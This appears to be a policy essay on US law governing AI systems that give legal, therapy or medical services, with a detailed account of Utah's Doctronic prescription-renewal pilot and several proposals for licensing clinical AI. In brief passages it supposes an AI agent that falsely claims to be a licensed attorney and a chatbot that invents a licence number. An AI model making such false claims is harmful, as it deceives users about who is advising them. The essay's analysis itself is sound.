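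Brokamp had lost a similar challenge to New York's rules in 2023, also under intermediate scrutiny, so the same test can produce different results depending on how much explanation a judge demands. NASW, the national social workers' association, stresses that the D.C. decision is narrow and left the District's licensing laws in place. The decision would be of limited help to a chatbot company, because Brokamp had already proved her qualifications to one state.

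### Three limits on one AI agent

Suppose a company sells an AI agent to New Yorkers who are being sued over debts. The agent tells a customer that it is a licensed attorney, advises her which boxes to tick on a court form, and files it for her. A state might try to forbid any of these acts.

The ban on filing is the easiest to defend. Filing an answer prevents a default judgment, so it changes the customer's legal position in a way that advice alone doesn't. The ban also leaves the agent free to tell her anything about the case. A prescription has similar legal force because it authorises a pharmacist to supply a drug. Wynn gave writing one as an example of words that can count as professional conduct, and *Chiles* stressed that the counsellor didn't prescribe anything. The Second Circuit left open whether drafting pleadings and appearing in court are speech or conduct. A ban on drafting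 would be harder to defend than a ban on filing, especially if the customer reviewed the draft and submitted it herself.

A ban on claiming to be an attorney is nearly as secure when the claim is false and helps to sell the service. Fraud is one of the few categories of speech that states may restrict because of their content, and a state can enforce the ban without deciding whether the advice counted as practising law. The limits of protection for false speech are uncertain, though. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A false claim by a character in an obvious role-playing game could therefore be easier to defend than one by the debt agent.

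States have a harder time enforcing title rules against true statements. The Center for Individual Rights, which is challenging a Louisiana law, argues in its *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* that a state can't ban accurate speech to give licensed practitioners a competitive advantage. If a company truthfully advertises that it trained a chatbot on clinical guidelines, a licensing board might say this implies a medical licence. The company could reply that the state is suppressing a fact that customers want to know. A court had already accepted a related argument when it stopped Oregon from reserving the word "engineer" on its own.

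It is hardest to predict whether courts would uphold the ban on telling the customer which boxes to tick. New York would rely on *Upsolve*, which involved the same kind of form and advice. The state could add that it isn't taking sides, and that bad advice can make a defendant lose her case. Those are good arguments, and in New York they would probably win for now.

The company would have at least one argument that Upsolve lacked. Kaplan described New York's rules as "a restriction on speech rather than an outright prohibition" because anyone could give the advice after obtaining a licence. Software can't go to law school or sit the bar exam, so for the company the restriction looks much more like a prohibition. The state could answer that the company may put the software under a lawyer's supervision, and that the court in *Capital Associated Industries* upheld a ban on corporate practice.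 But if New York bars everyone from offering the software directly to customers, however well it performs, a judge might want evidence that supervision or testing would protect customers less well than the ban does.

The same difficulty is greater for bans on AI therapy, because *Chiles* treated talk therapy itself as speech. Nevada and Illinois can defend their laws as viewpoint-neutral, since they forbid a chatbot to treat anxiety regardless of what it tells the patient. New Hampshire's rejected bill had a definition of therapeutic communication that would have been harder to defend, because it included offering reassurance or empathy.

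### Does a chatbot have free speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

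The first argument against free-speech protection is that no human is speaking. No one at the company chose or even knew the words that the model produced for the boy. Conway drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system. *Chiles* also describes free speech as a right of individuals to think and speak as they choose, a description that fits software poorly.

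AI companies can answer that people build the models, choose how they should respond and publish the results. They can also rely on the rights of the people who read the output. Someone who asks a chatbot about a debt wants information, and the Second Circuit in *Upsolve* repeated the Supreme Court's statement that creating and disseminating information is speech. If output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Courts are unlikely to accept that, so some protection based on users' rights seems more likely.

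Even then, users' rights wouldn't necessarily defeat a licensing rule. In her *Chiles* dissent, Jackson argued that patients have a limited interest in hearing every medical opinion because they can't easily tell which treatment is best. Many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can't easily tell either. Her argument failed to save Colorado's law, but it may carry more weight for a rule that doesn't suppress a viewpoint. If a court decided instead that AI output wasn't speech, the state would usually need only a rational basis for its rule, and the uncertainty about tailored advice would largely disappear.

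### Why Section 230 is a weak shield

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws, so it can block a state's enforcement action as well as a private lawsuit. But it doesn't cover information that the service helped create, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information.

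In the Pennsylvania case, Section 230 might therefore protect Character Technologies from liability for displaying a user's description of Emilie, but probably not for a licence number that its own model invented.

A company might argue that Section 230 protects it because a model is a neutral tool that only rearranges its training data in response to a user's prompt. That argument could help if the model repeated a passage that a user had pasted in, but it doesn't account for a false licence number or a new legal motion. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, though his remark wasn't a ruling. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

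The statute is even less relevant when an agent acts. A state that penalises a company because its agent filed a claim or ordered a drug isn't treating the company as the publisher of someone else's words.

This defence also conflicts somewhat with the free-speech one. To use Section 230, the company must attribute the words to someone else, but its own First Amendment claim is stronger if the words are its own. Relying on users' right to receive information avoids this conflict, which may explain why Character Technologies found that argument attractive.

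### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump called for a single national policy on AI and opposed state laws that obstructed it. He created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

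An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the task force still needs a legal argument that a court will accept, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. A rule against false licence claims should be fairly safe from the FTC argument, because it doesn't require a chatbot to replace a true statement with a false one.

The order called for a legislative proposal that would exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on governments' own use of AI. It didn't list professional licensing among the exemptions. But the order targeted state AI laws, and a medical practice act that applies to everyone isn't obviously one of those. Nevada's AB 406 and California's AB 489 are more exposed because they explicitly regulate AI systems.

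AI-specific laws make it clearer which company is responsible, but they are easier to challenge as state AI policy than older licensing laws. A legislature could reduce that risk by forbidding any business to claim a licence falsely, "through software or otherwise", and making the business liable.

Congress has the power to decide whether states may enforce these limits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override unduly burdensome state AI laws but let states enforce general laws, including fraud laws, against AI developers and users. It also recommended that states not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

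If Congress adopted that approach, ordinary licensing laws would have a good chance of surviving, because unlicensed practice is already unlawful without AI. Nevada's rule for professionals would be less likely to survive, because it restricts licensed therapists from using AI to assess patients, which they may lawfully do without it. Supporters of a national rule would argue that Congress should remove such burdens, since a company can't easily build a different product for each state. States would answer that they have always decided how their licensees may practise, and that a therapist's qualifications don't make an untested tool safe.

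### Medical software and the FDA

Federal medical device law creates a narrower conflict. It bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this law blocked state injury claims against a device that had passed the FDA's full approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI medical devices have reached the market through that kind of clearance.

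The maker of an approved therapy app could argue that a state ban on AI therapy adds a requirement to a device the FDA has already found safe and effective. The state could reply that it regulates who may treat patients, not how the app works. That reply is stronger for a general licensing law than for a rule that specifically bars software from performing the function the FDA approved. Vermont reduces the risk of a conflict with federal law by allowing FDA-authorised tools that a professional prescribes or recommends. The maker of a general chatbot that has never been through FDA review can't make the app maker's argument.

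Federal law depends on state licensing for prescriptions. The federal drug statute allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only when a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer such drugs has prescribed them, and states issue those licences.

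## What happened when Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the health company Doctronic process prescription renewals, but for at least seven months a physician had to approve each one before it went to a pharmacy. The published results therefore show how often physicians agreed with the system, but not how it performs when nobody checks its decisions first.

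Utah used a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that temporarily relaxes named rules for one company on stated conditions. The state's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to negotiate these contracts. The office can't grant one alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The field's regulator must also sign, and in this case that was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, on a document still headed "Draft", and the state announced the programme on 6 January.

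### Which rules the state relaxed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The licensing division promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The promise covers only renewals, so ordinary licensing law still applies to Doctronic's general health chatbot. It also binds only the division, so patients can still sue and other state bodies can still act.

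Utah also exempts Doctronic from some telehealth rules. Human telehealth providers in the state must keep medical records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic's AI doesn't have to.

In its most surprising concession, the division agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who never deals with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". The written standards may be unchanged, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them. An engineer who sealed an AI agent's calculations with as little involvement could lose her licence. Naming a doctor probably also helps satisfy the federal rule on prescriptions, which Utah can't waive.

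### From request to pharmacy

The original agreement listed 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs as a precaution. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

Suppose a man in Utah has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Doctronic must first tell him that he is dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. He uploads his ID and a selfie and pays a $4 fee, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). He also photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches his and looks him up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records from most pharmacies. It then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working,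 what else he takes, and whether he has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or recent lab tests. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist can see that an AI system issued it.

The system must send the case to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows that the patient's doctor has since changed the dose, if his answers conflict, if he may be having complications, or if his case falls outside clinical guidelines. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

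An auditor could easily check whether the system escalated a changed dose, but "clinical complexity" is a much vaguer trigger because the agreement refers to predetermined safety thresholds without stating them.

### Does the state count patients or prescriptions?

The signed agreement defines the first two phases of physician review by number of patients. In Phase 1, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, they retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In Phase 3, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

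The office has since changed the rule for leaving Phase 1. Each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the office's approval before moving to Phase 2. The office's FAQ describes the earlier threshold as 250 filled prescriptions in total, which differs slightly from the agreement.

This is a considerable improvement, because under the old rule Doctronic could have finished Phase 1 with hundreds of blood-pressure renewals and hardly any for blood thinners. If the office groups drugs by the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class can leave Phase 1. Rarely requested classes, such as eye drops for glaucoma, might not leave it during the trial.

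The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a passing score. A company or an outsider reading it couldn't tell whether a rate of 91% would be good enough.

### The first five months

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI sent the other 28% to a physician. The physicians thought the referral was appropriate in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest.

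At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of those and question about 65. The AI would send the remaining 280 requests to a physician, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

When physicians questioned a recommendation, they wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI's recommendation in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

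The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had objected. This second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two physicians had independently reviewed every recommendation, the second might have objected to some that the first accepted.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the physicians based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. If a patient had left out a recent kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could all have approved the same bad renewal.

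Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations and questioned about one in 11, so they weren't simply approving everything. But when they called an escalation overcautious, they were supporting a change that would help the company. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The AI office said it welcomed the system's caution and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

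Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 200, the AI would have recommended renewal in 144 of them, and the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Even if none of the 144 renewals had caused serious harm, the rate of serious harm could be as high as about 2%, or one renewal in 50. A sample of this size is large enough to detect frequent errors but too small to rule out rare, dangerous ones.

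About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at worst. But a physician approved every renewal, so the good record may be due as much to the physicians as to the software. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

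The office has started an independent evaluation. As of early December 2026, neither its results nor a move to Phase 2 seems to have been announced. The agreement's first term was due to end in October, and the office had said that any extension would need a separate decision, which it doesn't seem to have announced.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that the state had told the board about it only once the system was live. In their view, a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise someone may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Doctronic had promised to share its benchmark results with the board in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement.

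The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

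The board dealt with that last objection on 21 May. Its minutes record a unanimous vote in an open meeting to ratify the letter, although two of the members present explained why they hadn't signed it (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

The state's main argument defends Phase 1 well but doesn't address the concern about Phase 2. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to an AI system approving renewals "without contemporaneous physician review". The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed the call for suspension. Once any group of drugs enters Phase 2, the state will need a different reason to let the system keep renewing them, such as independent evidence that it is safe.

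The board's description fit good practice better than ordinary practice. The AI office later pointed out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue after only a limited look at the patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The fair comparison for Doctronic is the renewal a patient would otherwise get, which may be hurried or never happen.

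The dispute gave the board more influence but no veto. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, complained that officials had essentially told members they had no say. The same report noted that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. At a meeting on 18 June, board members discussed forming a working group with the AI office (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026). The office now says a board working group meets with it regularly and comments on proposed pilots.

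### Should the AI need a patient's health record?

Surescripts records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show lab results, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. If a hospital took the man off lisinopril last week, the pharmacy record might still show a valid prescription. Doctronic's AI would then depend on him to mention the hospital visit.

The office considered this problem in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It conceded that long-term illness, which the pilot targets, is where a patient's history matters most. It set out three options:

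- **Option A:** Doctronic must obtain the patient's health record or hold a free telehealth appointment before the AI can renew anything.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend both, but a patient may decline and give a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office chose Option B. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and worried that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help. But Option A would have let those people take a free appointment instead of producing a record, so it would have excluded only patients who had no retrievable record and refused the appointment.

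The office also argued that the drug list already left out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which notes that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug also on the list.

Its proposals for individual drugs were more convincing. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding before every refill and, if the patient reported any, refer them to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would need to see a physician at around day 90 and have current lab results on file. The AI could never renew a short, tapering course of steroids by itself. These rules are easier to check than a general duty to escalate complex cases, because an auditor can look for a date or a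 test result.

The memo also recommended dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The office has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills. The office told the medical board that it had improved the health-record requirements and clarified the process for certain drugs.

### Who pays for a bad renewal?

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic must cover claims against the two state offices that arise from its work. But according to the May memo, the company asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the limit would usually have been $200.

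The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

These changes partly address a concern raised by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whom the office lists as an adviser. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. An injured patient might still struggle to show what a careful AI system should have done. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine* slides describe liability and any standard of care for AI as unsettled.

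Mello also warned that companies may change an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's plan to tune its system would be such a change. The company's agreement with Utah doesn't require it to restart Phase 1 after changing its model, so the first version's agreement rates could help justify releasing a less cautious version.

### Legion Health and the later pilots

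Utah's second prescribing agreement, with Legion Health, covers a narrower range of drugs and sets clearer targets. It allows AI to renew only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and all controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must refer a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. As with Doctronic, the state didn't waive liability for harm.

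Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests, and more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Both Doctronic's 91% and the more generous 97% would miss the first target. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count requests for more information differently.

A published target makes it much easier to tell whether a company should be given more freedom. But it also gives the company's reviewers a reason to agree with the AI, particularly when one more objection would delay the next phase. To check for this bias, independent physicians could re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewers agreed with the AI.

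The later pilots go beyond renewing a doctor's prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI may itself diagnose acne in adults and treat it with creams and gels, except in severe cases. At first, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops. Utah expanded into first-time prescribing apparently before publishing an independent evaluation of Doctronic. The office told the medical board that it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

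### How well do Doctronic's limits meet the four tests?

The limits on Doctronic's AI are clearest where the agreement lists specific drugs and actions. For example, the company can know before release that the AI may renew lisinopril but may not double the dose. The rules for escalating a patient are less clear, and the agreement gives no passing score, so it is hard to predict when physicians will stop reviewing each renewal.

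The records are unusually good. Doctronic must log every decision and send the state monthly figures, complaints and random excerpts from cases. Pharmacies keep their own records of what they dispense, so an inspector could check for drugs that aren't on the permitted list or changed doses without relying on Doctronic. A clinician would still have to judge whether the AI should have noticed a warning sign.

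Doctronic is also the obvious party to sanction. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then need a physician's authorisation for each renewal again. That is a strong threat to a company whose product depends on the exemption. The weakness is that the same office negotiated the pilot and decides whether it is going well, so the independent evaluation matters a great deal.

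The limits seem to block fairly little useful work. When the AI escalates a patient unnecessarily, the patient still reaches a physician, so the usual harm is a delay. People who need injectable drugs must renew them elsewhere. The larger burden falls on other companies, each of which has to negotiate its own temporary contract. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed formal licences for AI medical services instead.

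## Should an AI system hold a licence of its own?

An AI system could usefully go through something like a doctor's training, with exams, supervised practice and a limited list of tasks. But a company should probably hold the licence, because software can't pay compensation or worry about losing its livelihood. Most proposals so far come from medicine, and they differ on who would hold the licence and how it would define the permitted work.

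### Treating a model like a new doctor

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) suggested licensing AI somewhat as states license clinicians. By then the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 medical AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A language model can interpret a lab result, suggest a dose and answer a patient's question, so it is much harder to assess as a single device.

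According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the plan would require a system to pass national exams and then a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, the equivalent of a residency. Its licence would list the permitted functions, the patients it could treat and how independently it could act. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke the licence.

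Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel applied the idea in JAMA in April 2026 to AI that works without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its doctors. The system would have to do at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover defined tasks in that setting and need renewing every year or two.

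Suppose a woman comes to the clinic with a sore throat. Under the licence Bergman described, the system might take her history and recommend a test for strep, a bacterial infection, but a clinician would have to prescribe the antibiotic.

Tying the licence to a setting is a sensible precaution. Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection, as evidence that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients. But a company would need new evidence for each setting, which could delay the system's use in the rural clinics that need it most.

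Both groups want a federal body in charge. Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office's certification would bind the states, but Bergman would leave scope of practice, supervision and enforcement to them.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial accompanying the 2025 article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the idea "a clever thought experiment". They doubted that boards could easily gather the necessary expertise, and thought liability remained a "thorny question". Bressman and colleagues had partly answered that question by proposing that the supervising clinician and institution be liable when a system had a restricted licence or did high-risk work, and that the developer become liable as the system gained independence.

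### The Cicero Institute's company licence

The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has written a model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill gives the licence to a "corporate or legal entity" that operates the AI. It waives state bans on corporations practising medicine as far as needed to license that entity. In California, such a waiver would remove the main obstacle to licensing a company.

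Whether a company needs the licence depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. The bill defines four levels of autonomy:

- Informational AI provides data without suggesting a clinical action.
- Advisory AI suggests possible diagnoses or treatments to a clinician or patient, who decides what to do.
- Supervised autonomous AI carries out a diagnosis or treatment plan while a licensed human can intervene.
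- Fully autonomous AI does so without a human supervising each case.

The table shows when the operator needs a licence.

| Patient's condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventive care** | No | No | Only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Yes |
| **Chronic or non-critical** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Critical or time-sensitive** | No | If people rely on it in place of clinical judgment | Yes | Yes |

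Each licence also belongs to a class. Class A covers services that rely on state authority rather than FDA clearance, class B covers software the FDA has authorised, and class C covers therapy, coaching or monitoring that doesn't involve diagnosis. A company with a fully autonomous licence could let its AI diagnose the woman's strep throat and prescribe penicillin. The bill would let the AI prescribe any drug except controlled substances, although a particular licence could allow less.

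An inspector may need a doctor's help to apply these categories. A tool that advises people about heartburn needs no licence, while one that people rely on to manage a heart attack does, and users of either may begin by describing chest pain. The bill classifies a condition by what the operator could reasonably have known at the time. That is fair to the operator, but it means that deciding whether a licence was necessary requires clinical judgment.

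Iowa's version has a gap. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* requires a licence for supervised AI that treats conditions "both chronic and noncritical" or both critical and time-sensitive. Ordinary strep throat fits neither category, so the bill neither requires a licence for supervised AI that treats it nor lists that AI as exempt. According to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026), the bill went to committee on 18 March 2026, with no later step recorded.

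The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for debate. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if legislators on the council's board approve it.

### Six votes to restrict

Under Cicero's bill, a nine-member board advises the state official who issues the licences. Four members must be licensed health professionals, though none has to be a physician. Another four are experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration, and one represents the public. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time.

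A general rule needs six votes, two-thirds of the board, if it materially narrows what licensees may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The health professionals and the public member have only five votes between them, so they can't pass a restriction without at least one of the other experts. The official must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Iowa's board would have eleven members, only one of whom must be a physician, and would need eight votes. Unlike Cicero's board, it would issue the licences itself.

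Cicero says the two-thirds rule stops health professionals from using safety as an excuse to protect their incomes. That worry is reasonable, and the Justice Department and the FTC had a similar one about lawyers in 2002. But the rule makes it harder to correct a standard that is too loose than one that is too strict. The official can still restrict a new licensee individually, for example by capping how many patients it sees or requiring physicians to review a certain number of its cases.

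New licensees normally spend at least two years under a provisional licence, but can apply to leave it early. The state has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the application needs a research-ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. An understaffed office could therefore let an AI system treat patients before anyone had decided it was safe.

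The state must also generally recognise an unrestricted licence from another state unless that state's rules are "materially less protective". This would give companies a reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest. Bergman's federal standard would remove that incentive, but Cicero wants states to keep control of medical practice.

### The FDA's competency tests

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that adapts methods of training and assessing clinicians for use in reviewing medical devices. The paper didn't propose a licence, and it left open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It stressed that it was neither guidance nor a policy change, and asked for comments by 19 October.

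The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to directing someone towards an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports several of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for confirmed strep ranks below starting stroke treatment autonomously. Advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only provides information.

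Insulin advice shows how much the choice of categories matters. Under Cicero's bill, a company could offer this advice without Cicero's licence by describing stable diabetes as a chronic, non-critical condition and its software as advisory. The FDA's approach seems safer here because it accounts for how badly a wrong answer could hurt the patient. The paper also says adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive.

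The FDA would test a device in two stages. The first would use benchmarks, which are repeatable tests done without treating patients. The paper lists ten areas for them, including recognising emergencies, gathering information and coping with different dialects. Sending everyone to an emergency department or refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure. The second stage would check the device in more realistic conditions, using methods that range from running it on past patients' records to a prospective clinical study, which the FDA wouldn't always require.

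In one of the ten areas, the tests would check whether an AI agent plans safely, notices when a tool has failed and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA didn't propose a separate framework for agents and asked whether they need additional oversight.

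The pass mark is undecided. The FDA suggested comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The panel would probably be the tougher standard, because its members can correct one another. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objected that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how companies should derive the design requirements behind their own pass marks. She thought those requirements should come before the choice of tests. Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years.

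### The federal bill on AI prescribing

Federal law requires a licensed practitioner's prescription, so a state that licensed an AI company to prescribe might still face a legal challenge. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would clarify that AI "can qualify as a practitioner" if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Unlike Cicero's bill, which licenses the company, this one would make the software itself the practitioner.

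According to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025), the bill doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe and in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. States and the FDA would have to set those limits. Physicians told Medscape that the bill "seems premature". Even Bressman and colleagues, who favour licensing, thought letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch".

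Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee the same day. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and the bill doesn't seem to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Law, finance and engineering

Nobody seems to have drafted a comparably detailed licence for an AI lawyer, financial adviser or engineer. Claudia Haupt calls for advance licensing of unsupervised systems, but in much more general terms. One option from the National Center for State Courts is to permit vetted legal AI tools, which would approve the product without admitting it to the bar.

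Finance, engineering and English law also have less need for a new licence, because regulators in those fields already license or register companies, such as Coinbase's subsidiary and Garfield.Law. An AI licence is more appealing in medicine because many states restrict or forbid the corporate practice of medicine and many places lack doctors.

### What an exam shows about a model

A medical exam tests only a small sample of what doctors do. It works fairly well for humans because people who have the tested knowledge usually have the other skills a doctor needs. Someone who can answer a question about meningitis has usually also learned to examine a stiff neck, notice when a parent is leaving something out and call for help when the case is beyond them. A model can learn the answers without reliably acquiring the other skills. It may diagnose meningitis correctly when an exam question supplies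 every relevant fact, yet miss it when a patient mentions only a headache.

The exam in Bergman's plan would exclude few current models. GPT-4 scored well above the pass mark on practice versions of it in 2023. A model may also have seen the questions during training, a problem the FDA paper acknowledges for public benchmarks.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the exam is only the first stage. Bakul Patel, a Google executive, and David Blumenthal, a Harvard professor, proposed a similar scheme but said that physician certification shouldn't be a "literal blueprint" for AI, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). The FDA's ten areas also include separate tests for abilities that usually come together in a doctor. These are good answers, but they rely much more on supervised practice.

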